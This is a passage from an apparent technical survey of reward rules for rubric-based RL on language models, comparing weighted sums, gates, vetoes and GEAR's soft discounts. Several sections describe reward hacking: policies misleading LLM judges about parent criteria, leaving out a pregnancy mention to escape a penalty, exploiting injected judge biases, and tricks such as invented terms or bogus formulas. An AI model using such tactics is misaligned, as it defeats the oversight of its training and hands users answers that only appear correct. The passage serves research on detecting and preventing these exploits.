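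| Judge | Agreement | Wrongly credited | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

The last two columns are shares of all verdicts. The judge's wrong credits make up a larger share of the verdicts on criteria that a response fails.

### When a good answer needs many correct verdicts

Wrong refusals add up when an answer has to pass several checks. If a perfect answer needs $k$ separate passes and the judge gets each right 95% of the time, the answer's chance of passing all of them is $0.95^k$, which is 86% for three checks, 77% for five and 60% for ten. One wrong refusal would remove a tenth of the reward under a weighted sum of ten equal criteria, but it removes the whole reward when all ten are essential and failing any one is a veto.

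The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, whose mask zeroes the reward when an essential criterion fails, has data to test this. Its trained judge was right on 95.0% of individual criteria and got every criterion right in 87.3% of responses. With an average of 3.15 criteria per response, independent errors would put the second figure at about 85%. The observed figure is higher, so errors cluster slightly in the same responses. If accuracy kept falling at the observed rate as criteria were added, about 65% of perfect answers would pass all ten checks, compared with 60% under independence.

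In practice, a hard gate can withhold far more valid credit than expected from these figures. In Lv and colleagues' hand-labelled pairs where the response had met the parent, the hard gate kept only 23% of the credit the child criteria had earned. The training judge, Qwen3-8B, is small, and a child criterion loses its credit if the judge wrongly fails any criterion above it in the chain.

### The payoff for misleading the judge about the parent

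A policy can also learn to produce false passes. Suppose an answer to the potassium question meets B, C and D but never says that the level is normal. If its wording persuades the judge that it also meets A, the reward rises to 1.0 under every rule, but the size of the increase depends on the rule. The soft discount in the table has a retention factor of 0.2, so it keeps 20% of B's credit when A fails. This illustrative calculation uses only criterion scores of 0 and 1.

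| Rule | Reward if A fails | Reward if the judge wrongly passes A | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Soft discount | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Child gate | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Veto | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The policy gains more reward from misleading the judge about A when the rule is stricter. Under each rule, a perfect answer loses the same amount if the judge wrongly fails it on A.

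If eight answers differ only in that one of them misleads the judge, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 under all four rules, because GRPO removes the scale of the rewards. The choice of rule matters when answers also differ in other ways. For an answer that lacks both A and D, adding D earns 0.1 under the weighted sum, the soft discount and the child gate. Misleading the judge about A earns 4, 6.4 and 7 times as much under those rules, respectively. Under the veto, adding D earns nothing until the judge passes A.

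A response that only appears to meet A earns exactly as much as one that does. A gate therefore strengthens the incentive to fake A as well as the incentive to meet it, and the policy will tend to learn whichever behavior it finds first.

### How quickly a policy finds a judge's weakness

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with artificial biases because real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to trace a policy's behaviour to any one of them. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a known bias to an ordinary judge. A second judge looks for a particular feature, and the response gets a bonus of 0.5 if it is present. The training reward is the sum of the ordinary score and the bonus, and the researchers track the two separately.

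The features were specific words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself and a specific output format. For each feature, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B twice with a bonus, once on following instructions and once on medical conversations. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias, and the total reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. The exploitation also hurt benchmark results. Training on medical conversations without a bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but with a bonus for self-praise the score fell to 36.1.

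Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. It started early when the feature was already associated with good answers at the beginning of training. It began by step 116 when the odds of finding the feature were about the same in good and bad answers, but after step 450 when the odds in good answers were about half those in bad answers.

After that, how fast the feature spread depended mainly on how easily the model could produce it. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the required format in 66% of attempts and the other features in at least 95%. In the run with the format bias, the share of high-scoring responses with the feature took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. In the other five runs that led to exploitation, the feature's incidence rose by at least 40% within 100 steps.

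Wang and colleagues added their bonus to the reward and didn't test gates, so their results can't show whether a gate makes exploitation worse. The results suggest, though, that how much reward an exploit earns matters less than how easy it is to find and perform, so the choice of parent criterion is important for a gate. Answers that read a lab value correctly probably often sound certain about it. If the judge mistakes certainty for a correct reading, the policy is likely to learn early in training to sound certain.

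Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar process with judges that had only their natural weaknesses. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three frontier models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical prompts, the share rose from 39% to 65% over training, while with GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21%. Using a judge's error rate on ordinary answers therefore makes the calculations above too optimistic, especially if the judge is weak. These runs used a weighted sum, where a false pass earns only the weight of one criterion. With a gate, a false pass on a parent would also allow credit for its children.

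### Escaping a penalty

If the parent criterion is an activation condition for a penalty, the policy gains by failing the parent. In Lv and colleagues' pregnancy example, a response that doesn't mention the patient is pregnant escapes the penalty for recommending an unsafe drug. GEAR is a soft method, but it discards the child's entire score when an activation condition fails, so it works like a hard gate for these conditions.

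Write $w$ for the weight of the mention and $v$ for the size of the penalty. A response that recommends the unsafe drug then gets the following number of points from the two criteria:

- $w - v$ if it mentions the pregnancy
- 0 if it doesn't

A careless response scores higher by leaving out the pregnancy whenever the penalty $v$ exceeds the parent's own weight $w$. Suppose the mention is worth 2 points, the penalty is 5, and the rubric has 10 positive points in total. A careless response that acknowledges the pregnancy gets $(2 - 5)/10 = -0.3$ in reward from these two criteria, while one that ignores it gets 0. If the mention also activates other criteria that earn points, the penalty must be larger before leaving it out raises the score.

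A safe answer that mentions the pregnancy still does best, with a gain of 0.2, but to give one the policy has to know which drugs are unsafe. If it recommends an unsafe drug in a share $q$ of its answers, mentioning the pregnancy earns $w - qv$ on average. Silence then earns more when $q > w/v$, which is 40% in this example. If the rubric's author included the mention only as a condition and gave it almost no weight, silence earns more even when the policy rarely recommends an unsafe drug. A plain weighted sum would avoid this problem, because the penalty would apply to both careless responses and the mention would always be worth 2 points.

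Reading the condition from the prompt removes this incentive. The careless response then gets $w - v$ if it mentions the pregnancy and $-v$ if it doesn't, so mentioning it always increases the reward. This needs no extra judge calls during training, since the model that builds GEAR's dependency graph could check such conditions beforehand.

Developers can test for these exploits before training, much as *EvidenceAgentBench* uses an empty answer to find unearned penalties. To test a gate, they can compare the rewards for two answers that have the same fault, only one of which leaves out the condition. If the answer without the condition gets the higher reward, the policy can learn to leave it out too.

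### Checking the parent with a program

A policy has fewer ways to mislead a judge if a program does part of the checking. For criteria with a definite answer, such as a number, a time or a position in an image, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses a language model to extract the value that the response states and a program to compare it with the correct one. The extracting model sees neither the image nor the correct value, so it can't supply an answer that the response never gave. This method could check 61% of the criteria in the test data.

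To test how easily the system could be fooled, the researchers built 1,000 abnormal responses, divided equally among four types: those that discussed the problem without giving a final answer, those that were off topic, those that gave a plausible wrong answer, and those that used tricks found in a deliberate search for weaknesses. One trick was to replace the answer with an invented technical term, and another was to write a complicated formula and claim that it simplifies to the right value. The table shows accuracy on ordinary responses and, for three of the abnormal types, how often the system gave undeserved credit.

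| Setting | Accuracy, ordinary responses | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Tricks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| No program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Correct values visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |

Off-topic responses rarely got credit in any setting. On ordinary responses, the version without the program was slightly more accurate than the full method. A developer who compared judges only on ordinary responses would choose the version without the program, which is easier to fool.

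The improvement is a modest one to four percentage points, and the tricks still worked in 18% of cases with the full method. They worked more often on the criteria that a program checks (21.4%) than on those left to the judge (13.7%). The program compares exactly, but a response can still mislead the model that extracts the value. The audit used a fixed set of responses, so it doesn't measure how far a policy would exploit the remaining errors during training.

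Requiring several checks makes bluffing harder. If a trick works on 18% of criteria and errors are independent, the judge will pass a response on two essential criteria it doesn't meet only 3% of the time. But a response that misses just one essential criterion needs only one mistake by the judge to pass. Each extra check also makes the judge more likely to wrongly reject a good answer.

### Adding vetoes against tricks found in training

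Developers can't foresee every way a policy will exploit a rubric, so *CARE* adds vetoes as exploits appear. Before training, GPT-4.1 is given the rubric and writes a reference answer for each prompt. At each training step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring response with this reference and checks whether the response really meets the criteria or exploits them. If the judge finds an exploit, it either rewrites the criterion or adds a veto, which is a constraint that sets the whole reward to zero when violated.

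In one case, the user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, and the rubric required only that the response be a script. The policy wrote Python code. *CARE* added the requirement that the response be a broadcast script, not a computer program. In another case, the policy answered an Arabic prompt in a mixture of Arabic, Chinese characters and special symbols, and *CARE* added a constraint against switching languages.

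An ablation with Qwen2.5-7B isolates the effect of the veto. Every row after the first uses only the part of *CARE* that repairs exploited criteria. The second row averages the new constraints with the other criteria, so a response can offset a violation by scoring well on other criteria.

| Training reward | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 2.65 |
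| Repairs without a veto | 3.4 | 80.8 | 2.80 |
| Repairs with a veto | 5.3 | 82.9 | 2.91 |
| Repairs with a veto, no reference answer | 4.4 | 77.4 | 2.57 |

The veto helps on all three benchmarks, but it depends on correct constraints because, as *CARE* acknowledges, it enforces a mistaken constraint as strictly as a correct one. Two frontier models reviewed the judge's decisions about exploits, and both agreed with 95.2% of them when the judge had the reference answer, compared with 65.3% when it didn't. Without the reference, training gave worse results on InfoBench and FollowBench than leaving the rubric unchanged.

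The method also needs a reliable reference answer for each prompt, and it made each training step 41% slower. But the policy trained with the full method, which also adds criteria for quality, kept improving throughout its 300 steps. With the fixed rubric, the policy's win rate against the GPT-4.1 answers peaked around step 100 and then declined.

New vetoes can come too late. In *CARE*, a revised rubric takes effect when the same prompt comes up again, about 94 steps later. In most of the CHERRL runs that led to exploitation, a shortcut spread widely within that time. If 95% of the responses to a prompt use the shortcut by then, the new veto rejects all eight responses in about two thirds of the prompt's groups of eight. Those groups give no learning signal, so the policy has few chances to unlearn the shortcut.

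Noticing exploitation early therefore helps. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs and compares early responses with late ones. Its best version found the start of exploitation in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers are under the same policy when the rubric is removed. With weak judges, this gap stopped shrinking midway through training while the training reward kept rising. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the frontier models gave the policy its highest reward, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

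*Rubric Dropout* makes tricks harder to learn by scoring all responses to a prompt on the same random part of the rubric. Combining it with gates could cause two problems. If the method drops A but keeps B, a response can earn credit for B without meeting A. If it drops a veto, the trick that the veto forbids can raise the reward again for that step. Developers could avoid both problems by exempting vetoes and always dropping a parent together with its children.

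## Soft discounting: shrinking credit when the parent is in doubt

A hard gate with a threshold of 0.5 gives a child criterion no credit when its parent scores 0.49 and full credit when the parent scores 0.51. Few judges are precise enough to justify such a jump. A soft discount lowers the child's credit gradually as the parent's score falls, and often leaves the child a little credit even when the parent has clearly failed. GEAR (Lv et al.) applies this kind of discount along every link in a rubric's dependency graph.

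### GEAR's rule for a single parent

GEAR treats each criterion as an event that either happens or doesn't, such as "the reply says that the level is normal". The judge can't be certain, so its score $s_i$ serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Each link also has a retention factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the share of the child's score that survives if the parent fails. The rule for a child $i$ with one parent $j$ follows in three steps:

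1. If the parent holds, the child keeps its whole score, $s_i$.
2. If the parent fails, the child keeps only $\lambda s_i$.
3. The parent holds with probability $q_j$ and fails with probability $1 - q_j$, so GEAR takes the average of the two cases, weighted by these probabilities.

The child's adjusted score is therefore

$$q_i = q_j\, s_i + (1 - q_j)\,\lambda\, s_i = s_i\,\big(q_j + (1 - q_j)\lambda\big)$$

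The multiplier in brackets lies between $\lambda$ and 1, so a parent can lower its child's score but never raise it. A criterion without parents keeps the judge's score.

Lv and colleagues set the retention factor by the type of link: 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation condition. They use the same three values for medicine, writing and law. The reward is then the usual weighted sum with adjusted scores in place of the judge's:

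$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i q_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

In the potassium reply, criterion A (the level is normal) has no parent and keeps its 0.2. It is a strong prerequisite of B (low potassium is an unlikely cause), so B's multiplier is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, and its score falls from 0.9 to 0.324. C (the muscle strain) keeps its 0.9. It is a weak prerequisite of D (the warm compresses), whose multiplier is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96, and D's score falls only to 0.864. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the reward is

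$$\frac{4 \times 0.2 + 3 \times 0.324 + 2 \times 0.9 + 1 \times 0.864}{10} = 0.444$$

The table shows what this does to the whole potassium group, with the group-normalised advantage in brackets.

| Response | Weighted sum | GEAR | Child gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The example reply | 0.62 (+0.43) | 0.44 (+0.06) | 0.35 (−0.18) |
| 2. Meets all four criteria | 0.90 (+1.37) | 0.87 (+1.54) | 0.90 (+1.61) |
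| 3. Strain and compresses only | 0.34 (−0.50) | 0.31 (−0.39) | 0.31 (−0.31) |
| 4. Blames low potassium | 0.10 (−1.30) | 0.07 (−1.21) | 0.06 (−1.13) |

GEAR removes most of the push towards the example reply but doesn't reverse it. In this group, training would discourage the reply only if the retention factor for B were below about 0.08. The second response loses a little credit, although it meets every criterion, because the judge gives A and C only a 90% probability of being met.

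Penalties shrink in the same way. Under a weighted sum, the penalty for a missing caveat lowers the reward by 0.18 for a response that only asks questions. If "gives clinical advice" is the activation condition and scores 0.1, multiplying by that score reduces the missing-caveat score from 0.9 to 0.09 and the deduction from 0.18 to 0.018.

### From the weighted sum to the hard gate

With a retention factor of 1, the multiplier is $q_j + (1 - q_j) = 1$ whatever the parent's score, and GEAR becomes the weighted sum. With a retention factor of 0, the multiplier is $q_j$. If the parent's score can only be 0 or 1, the child then keeps all of its credit or none, as under a hard gate.

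A retention factor of 0 doesn't produce a hard gate if the parent's score can take intermediate values. The table shows both versions applied to the example reply, with the factor set to 0 on both links.

| Rule | Score for B | Score for D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (retention 1) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| GEAR's defaults | 0.324 | 0.864 | 0.444 |
| Retention 0, parents from 0 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.395 |
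| Retention 0, yes-or-no parents | 0 | 0.9 | 0.35 |

The judge's doubt about the parent gives B 0.18 in the third row, even though a certain parent failure would leave B no credit there. The retention factor adds the rest of the credit under soft discounting, and would do so even if the judge were certain that the parent had failed.

Lv and colleagues also define a single parameter, $\gamma$, that adjusts the strength of all the discounts by raising each retention factor to the power $\gamma$. Setting $\gamma = 0$ is defined as the weighted sum, and $\gamma = 1$ gives the default factors. At $\gamma = 2$, the retention factor is 0.36 for a weak prerequisite and 0.04 for a strong one.

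### Several parents and longer chains

If a child has several parents, GEAR multiplies their discounts:

$$q_i = s_i \prod_{j \in \text{parents of } i} \big(q_j + (1 - q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

Multiplying the parents' multipliers together is strict. A child with two strong prerequisites keeps 20% of its score if one of them fails and 4% if both do. Lv and colleagues tried three milder ways to combine the multipliers: the geometric mean, the arithmetic mean and the largest one. With one of two strong prerequisites met, the child would keep 45%, 60% and 100% of its score, respectively. The policy trained with the product averaged 72.6 over three benchmarks, compared with 70.5 for the geometric mean, 69.4 for the arithmetic mean and 68.8 for the largest multiplier. The choice directly affects only the 30% of dependent criteria that have more than one parent.

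GEAR works through the graph from the top, adjusting each parent's score before those of its children. Suppose a fifth criterion, E, depends strongly on B, and the judge scores E at 0.9. GEAR uses B's adjusted score of 0.324, which gives E a multiplier of 0.459 and a score of 0.41. If GEAR used the judge's original score of 0.9 for B, E's score would be 0.83, and the failure of A would hardly affect it.

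One pass through the graph is enough, and it takes 4.1 milliseconds per response on HealthBench, excluding the time spent on judging. Computing exact probabilities directly means summing over every combination of met and unmet criteria, which is 2,048 combinations for 11 criteria and more than four billion for 32.

The fast calculation is exact if no criterion has more than one parent, as in the potassium rubric, or if the parents of each criterion are independent of one another. It is inexact when parents share an ancestor. Suppose criteria B and C both depend strongly on A, and D depends strongly on both B and C. The judge scores A at 0.5 and the others at 1. The exact score for D is 0.56, but the fast calculation gives 0.46 because it multiplies the two discounts as if B and C failed independently, when they tend to fail together. In GEAR, this error can only make the score too low. A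 failed ancestor can lower its descendants' scores but never raise them, so it can't lower one parent's score while raising another's.

The errors are small in practice. On 5,000 HealthBench graphs, each with a response, the fast reward differed from the exact one by 0.0042 on average, with a correlation of 0.9968. On the smaller rubrics for writing and law, the correlation was above 0.999. But there were as many responses as rubrics, so the test probably compared responses to different prompts. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, whose rewards may be closer together. An error of 0.004 could change the order of two responses with nearly equal rewards. If the whole group's rewards were that close, dividing by their standard deviation would also magnify the error.

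### The discount as an expected value

Lv and colleagues describe the discount as a change in the child's probability. That reading is slightly strained, because the example reply states its conclusion about potassium whether or not it also explains the blood level. The discount can be read more naturally as a change in how much the conclusion is worth, which gives the same formula.

Suppose criterion B is worth its full weight $w$ to the reader if the reply meets A, and $\lambda w$ if it doesn't. If the judge's scores are correct probabilities and its doubts about A and B are independent, the expected worth of B is

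$$w\,s_B\,\big(q_A \times 1 + (1 - q_A) \times \lambda\big)$$

GEAR gives a child criterion credit equal to its expected worth. A hard gate does this only if the parent's verdict is certain and the child is worthless when the parent is not met. A weighted sum does this if the child is worth the same whether or not the parent is met.

The assumption that A and B are independent matters least here. With scores of 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B, the chance that the reply meets both is between 0.1 and 0.2, however the two are related. B's expected value is therefore between 0.26 and 0.34 of its weight, a range that includes GEAR's 0.324.

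The retention factor is harder to choose. GEAR uses the same value for every strong prerequisite, but the true conclusion in the potassium reply may deserve much more than 20% of its weight without the explanation, and a legal conclusion without any reasoning may deserve less. Lv and colleagues suggest learning a separate factor for each link as an extension.

They also say that the judge's scores need not be calibrated probabilities. The calculation works without calibration, but the expected-value argument requires it. Scores are calibrated if, for example, the criterion holds in 70% of the cases scored 0.7. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) notes that language model judges are known to be overconfident. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) measured the problem on 490 pairs of answers, with a judge that estimated the probability that a particular answer in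 each pair was the better one. That answer won 61% of the time when the judge's internal probabilities averaged 0.98, and 31% of the time when they averaged 0.03. The average error across the scale was 0.27, and it fell to 0.12 when the judge wrote out its probability. The GEAR judge also writes out its probabilities, but it checks single criteria instead of comparing answers.

An error of this size changes the discount considerably. If a strong prerequisite scores 0.03 but holds in 31% of such cases, the child keeps 22% of its score under GEAR, compared with 45% under the expected-value argument. If the prerequisite scores 0.98 but holds in 61% of such cases, the child keeps 98% instead of 69%.

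Overconfidence can also make the rule less soft. The probabilities that Fan and colleagues measured with Mistral-7B as judge were nearly yes-or-no verdicts. The average gap between met and unmet criteria was 0.7071 for the probabilities and 0.7068 for the verdicts. When nearly all parent scores are close to 0 or 1, GEAR's multiplier is nearly always close to 1 or to the retention factor $\lambda$, which then provides almost all the softening.

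If a program can check the parent, the parent is not in doubt, and the case for partial credit depends entirely on what the child is worth on its own. *H²R* (2026) tested this in mathematics, with a correct final answer as the parent and credit for the reasoning process as the child. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached an accuracy of 45.65% with a hard gate, 41.30% with a soft gate and 39.13% without a gate. With the soft gate, 18.7% of incorrect responses earned high process scores, while none did with the hard gate. However, the accuracies match 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so the two gates may differ by only two problems.

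### Why the best estimate need not be the best incentive

An expected value describes an existing response, but a reward also influences which responses the policy will write later, and these two purposes can conflict.

Suppose that B without A is worth half its 3 points, so the accurate retention factor is 0.5. A policy that states the conclusion without reading the blood level always earns 1.5 points. A policy that tries to read the level first earns all 7 points for A and B when it succeeds and nothing when it fails. Early in training it succeeds 20% of the time and averages 1.4 points, so the accurate reward favours the shortcut. With a retention factor of 0.2, the shortcut earns only 0.6 points, and training favours the careful policy. If practice raises the careful policy's success rate to 90%, it averages 6.3 points. *Multi-Reward Hacking* explains policies' drift towards brevity in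 the same way, as the result of a reliable small reward beating an unreliable large one. A developer may therefore want to give an unsupported child less credit than it is worth.

The spread of rewards across responses also affects training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when the reward has low variance over the responses the policy is likely to write, even if the reward ranks every pair of responses correctly. The paper's lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the bound ten times larger. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a less accurate reward with more variance sometimes worked better than training on the true reward. The same reward can also separate one model's typical responses well and another's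 badly, so no retention factor is best for every policy.

A soft discount has an advantage over a gate here because it rewards progress towards the parent. If the example reply's score on A rises by 0.1, its reward rises by 0.04 from A itself and by another 0.022 because B's discount shrinks. Under a child gate, the same increase adds only 0.04 until A reaches the threshold, when the reward rises by an extra 0.27 all at once.

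*What Broke & Why* (2026) argues for a smooth correctness gate, after a policy trained on a sum of rewards collapsed at step 1,302 and began collecting points for good behaviour while giving wrong answers. It argues that a hard gate destabilises updates near the threshold and gives an almost correct answer no signal. Its replacement multiplies the correctness score $f$ by its sigmoid, $\sigma(f)$. If $f$ runs from 0 to 1, the sigmoid only moves from 0.5 to 0.73, so this gate works much like ordinary multiplication by correctness. The paper also says that a smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO doesn't need that because it uses only the reward values of the sampled responses. Smoothness helps when it gives different values to responses that a hard gate would score the same.

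### Floors and bounded products

Other methods soften a multiplier without modeling probabilities. The table compares how much of the child's credit remains at different parent scores. The last row uses a penalty from *SCOPE-RL*, with the share of error-free reasoning steps as the parent's score.

| Rule | Parent at 0 | At 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
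| Plain product | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Floor of 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| GEAR, strong prerequisite | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.6 | 1 |
| *SCOPE-RL*, error penalty | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1 |

*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) trains models to predict past events, such as share prices and court rulings, from information available before a cutoff date. It multiplies the reward for an accurate prediction by coverage, the fraction of the listed evidence that the reasoning cites, but the multiplier never falls below 0.20. An accurate prediction whose reasoning cites none of that evidence therefore keeps 20% of its reward.

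The floor prevents some silent groups. If no response in a group cites any evidence, a plain product gives them all zero, but with the floor an accurate prediction still earns more than an inaccurate one. However, the floor makes the multiplier flat at low coverage, so a response that raises its coverage from 0 to 20% gains nothing. GEAR's formula with a retention factor of 0.2 also keeps 20% of the credit at zero coverage, but its multiplier rises as coverage increases from zero.

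Two more multipliers in the same reward have no floor. One reduces the reward proportionally if a response lists fewer than eight pieces of evidence, and the other if the reasoning has fewer than 120 words. An otherwise perfect response with four pieces of evidence and 60 words of reasoning keeps 25% of the reward.

Zhang and Stadie arrived at this design after three earlier versions failed. The first used a weighted sum of accuracy and compliance with the cutoff date but left out coverage, which fell from 88% to 53% within 50 steps. The third no longer broke down during training, but one model's responses shrank from 7–9 pieces of evidence to 3–5. The fourth added the two multipliers, without a floor, and a KL penalty. Responses then stayed close to their original length, though the multipliers may not be the only reason. Zhang and Stadie kept a hard rule for the cutoff date itself. If any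 response in a group uses information from after that date, accuracy adds nothing to the reward for any response in the group, and the reward depends almost entirely on how many claims in each response use such information.

*SCOPE-RL*, a method for training mathematical reasoning, also combines a hard gate with soft multipliers. A wrong answer gets zero. For a correct answer, a judge labels each of the $N$ reasoning steps as useful, mechanical, redundant, a needless reversal or an error, and the reward is

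$$S_u \times \prod_k (1 - c_k r_k) \times \frac{1}{1 + 0.5 \ln(N+1)}$$

Here $S_u$ is the share of useful steps, $r_k$ is the share of steps with the undesirable label $k$, and $c_k$ is its penalty weight: 0.05 for mechanical steps, 0.20 for redundant ones, 0.25 for reversals and 0.40 for errors. The last factor mildly favours shorter solutions. *SCOPE-RL* rejects a sum because a short solution could make up for poor reasoning. It also rejects a pure product because one bad category could reduce the whole reward to zero. Keeping every penalty weight below 1 prevents a category from doing this.

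Each penalty factor, $1 - c_k r_k$, has the same form as GEAR's multiplier. It equals $(1 - r_k) + r_k(1 - c_k)$, so if $r_k$ is treated as the probability that a condition fails, the retention factor is $1 - c_k$. This factor ranges from 0.95 for mechanical steps to 0.60 for errors.

These penalties have a limited effect. Suppose a correct solution has 20 steps, of which 12 are useful, 4 mechanical, 2 redundant, 1 a reversal and 1 an error. The four penalties reduce the reward by only 6%, while the share of useful steps reduces it by 40% and the length factor removes 60% of what is left. Because each step has only one label, the penalties could never remove more than 40%, even if every step were an error. But $S_u$ can fall to zero, so a correct solution with no useful steps gets zero reward.

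### Multiplying two continuous scores

The simplest soft rule multiplies two scores and gives neither any separate credit. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5 on safety-related prompts, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe. One reward model scores how helpful the response is and another how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1:

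$$r = h \times s$$

A response with a severe violation has $s = 0$ and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A response with a minor or borderline violation has $s$ between 0 and 1 and loses part of its reward. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives. Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general answer without the dangerous details scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0.09, 0.10 and 0.60. Averaging them would give 0.50, 0.55 and 0.80, so the first two responses would still get substantial rewards.

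Yuan and colleagues compared this training with their earlier approach, which taught a model either to comply or to refuse. In a controlled experiment, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the old one, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers to prompts about biological risks, 14.7% had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% for the older model o3. We would expect milder failures from a reward that falls with the severity of the violation. But GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, and neither comparison included a sum or a hard gate, so we can't conclude from these results that multiplication is the better rule.

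A product treats the two scores alike, so neither is the parent. It is the soft form of a complete group with two members. GEAR with a retention factor of 0 also multiplies the child's score by the parent's, but the parent keeps its own points. This difference matters when the scores are yes-or-no verdicts, because the product then equals the minimum of the two, the rule under which Qwen3-4B stopped reasoning and guessed in the brevity experiments. A low multiplier, like a veto, raises a reward that is already negative.

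*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) multiplies the task reward by a factor for length. When the task reward is 0 or 1, this is equivalent to a hard gate, because a wrong answer gets zero whatever its length. With a continuous task reward, a gate also needs a threshold. The paper tested several thresholds, adding a length reward only when the task reward was above the threshold. This led to lower task rewards and overly short responses, while multiplication matched ordinary GRPO on the task reward and still made responses shorter.

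The most direct test of multiplication against addition is in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its method, DARLING, multiplies a response's quality by its diversity, which is the share of the other responses in the group that differ from it in meaning. If two of four jokes about programming use the same pun, those two each have a diversity of 2/3 and the other two have 1. A joke with a quality of 0.9 that shares its pun then gets a reward of 0.6.

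The additive version puts both scores on the same scale before adding them, so that neither dominates. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first three columns are win rates in percent, and the last is the number of clearly different answers the model gives to one prompt.

| Reward | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Different answers |
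|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7 | 61.1 | 33.9 | 2.08 |
| Quality plus diversity | 53.2 | 69.2 | 32.7 | 5.23 |
| Quality times diversity | 55.2 | 68.8 | 31.1 | 5.49 |

Multiplication did better on AlpacaEval, but the differences on Arena-Hard were within the margin of error. Li, Zhang and colleagues chose multiplication mainly because it is simpler, with no need to match the scales or tune a mixing weight.

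DARLING also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because it can magnify noise in the scores. The same reasoning applies to any soft reward that takes many closely spaced values. If the true differences between responses have a standard deviation of 0.02 and the noise has one of 0.05, only 14% of the variance comes from true differences, and the division magnifies the noise along with them. Removing the division raised DARLING's AlpacaEval win rate from 51.6% to 55.2%, and the win rate for training on quality alone from 48.7% to 52.6%. It made little difference in mathematics, where a program checked the answers and the quality score was 0 or 1.

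## How soft discounts leak credit and get exploited

A soft discount leaves little credit for each child of a failed parent, but that credit can add up when several children share the parent. GRPO can also undo the discount entirely when it divides by the standard deviation.

### Leftover credit adds up

Suppose a parent has weight $w_p$, its children have a total weight of $W_c$, and every link has the retention factor $\lambda$. With scores of 0 or 1, a response that fails the parent and meets all the children earns $\lambda W_c$ points. A response that meets the parent and none of the children earns $w_p$. The first response gets the higher reward whenever

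$$\lambda W_c > w_p$$

The original potassium rubric is safe because B keeps only 0.6 points when A fails, and A is worth 4. In a longer rubric, however, A might be a strong prerequisite of eight conclusions about diet, tests and medication, each worth 3 points. A reply that states all eight conclusions without ever reading the blood level would then keep 0.2 × 24 = 4.8 points, more than the 4 points for a reply that reads the level correctly and stops there.

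Weak prerequisites leak more credit. With a retention factor of 0.6, the reply that ignores the level keeps 14.4 points, more than the 13 points (4 + 9) for a reply that reads the level and draws three of the eight conclusions.

Developers can check the condition for every parent before training, since the check needs only the weights and the dependency graph. If a parent fails, they can raise its weight or lower the retention factors of its children.

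An average leak per link hides this problem. Lv and colleagues report that GEAR reduced the average from 0.092 to 0.003 of the total weight, so 3.5% of the leaked credit remained. That is less than the 20% that a child always keeps under a single strong prerequisite. Most of the credit in this test must therefore have belonged to children with a failed activation condition or several failed parents. A rubric built mainly on single strong prerequisites would leak more than this average.

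### Group normalisation cancels the discount

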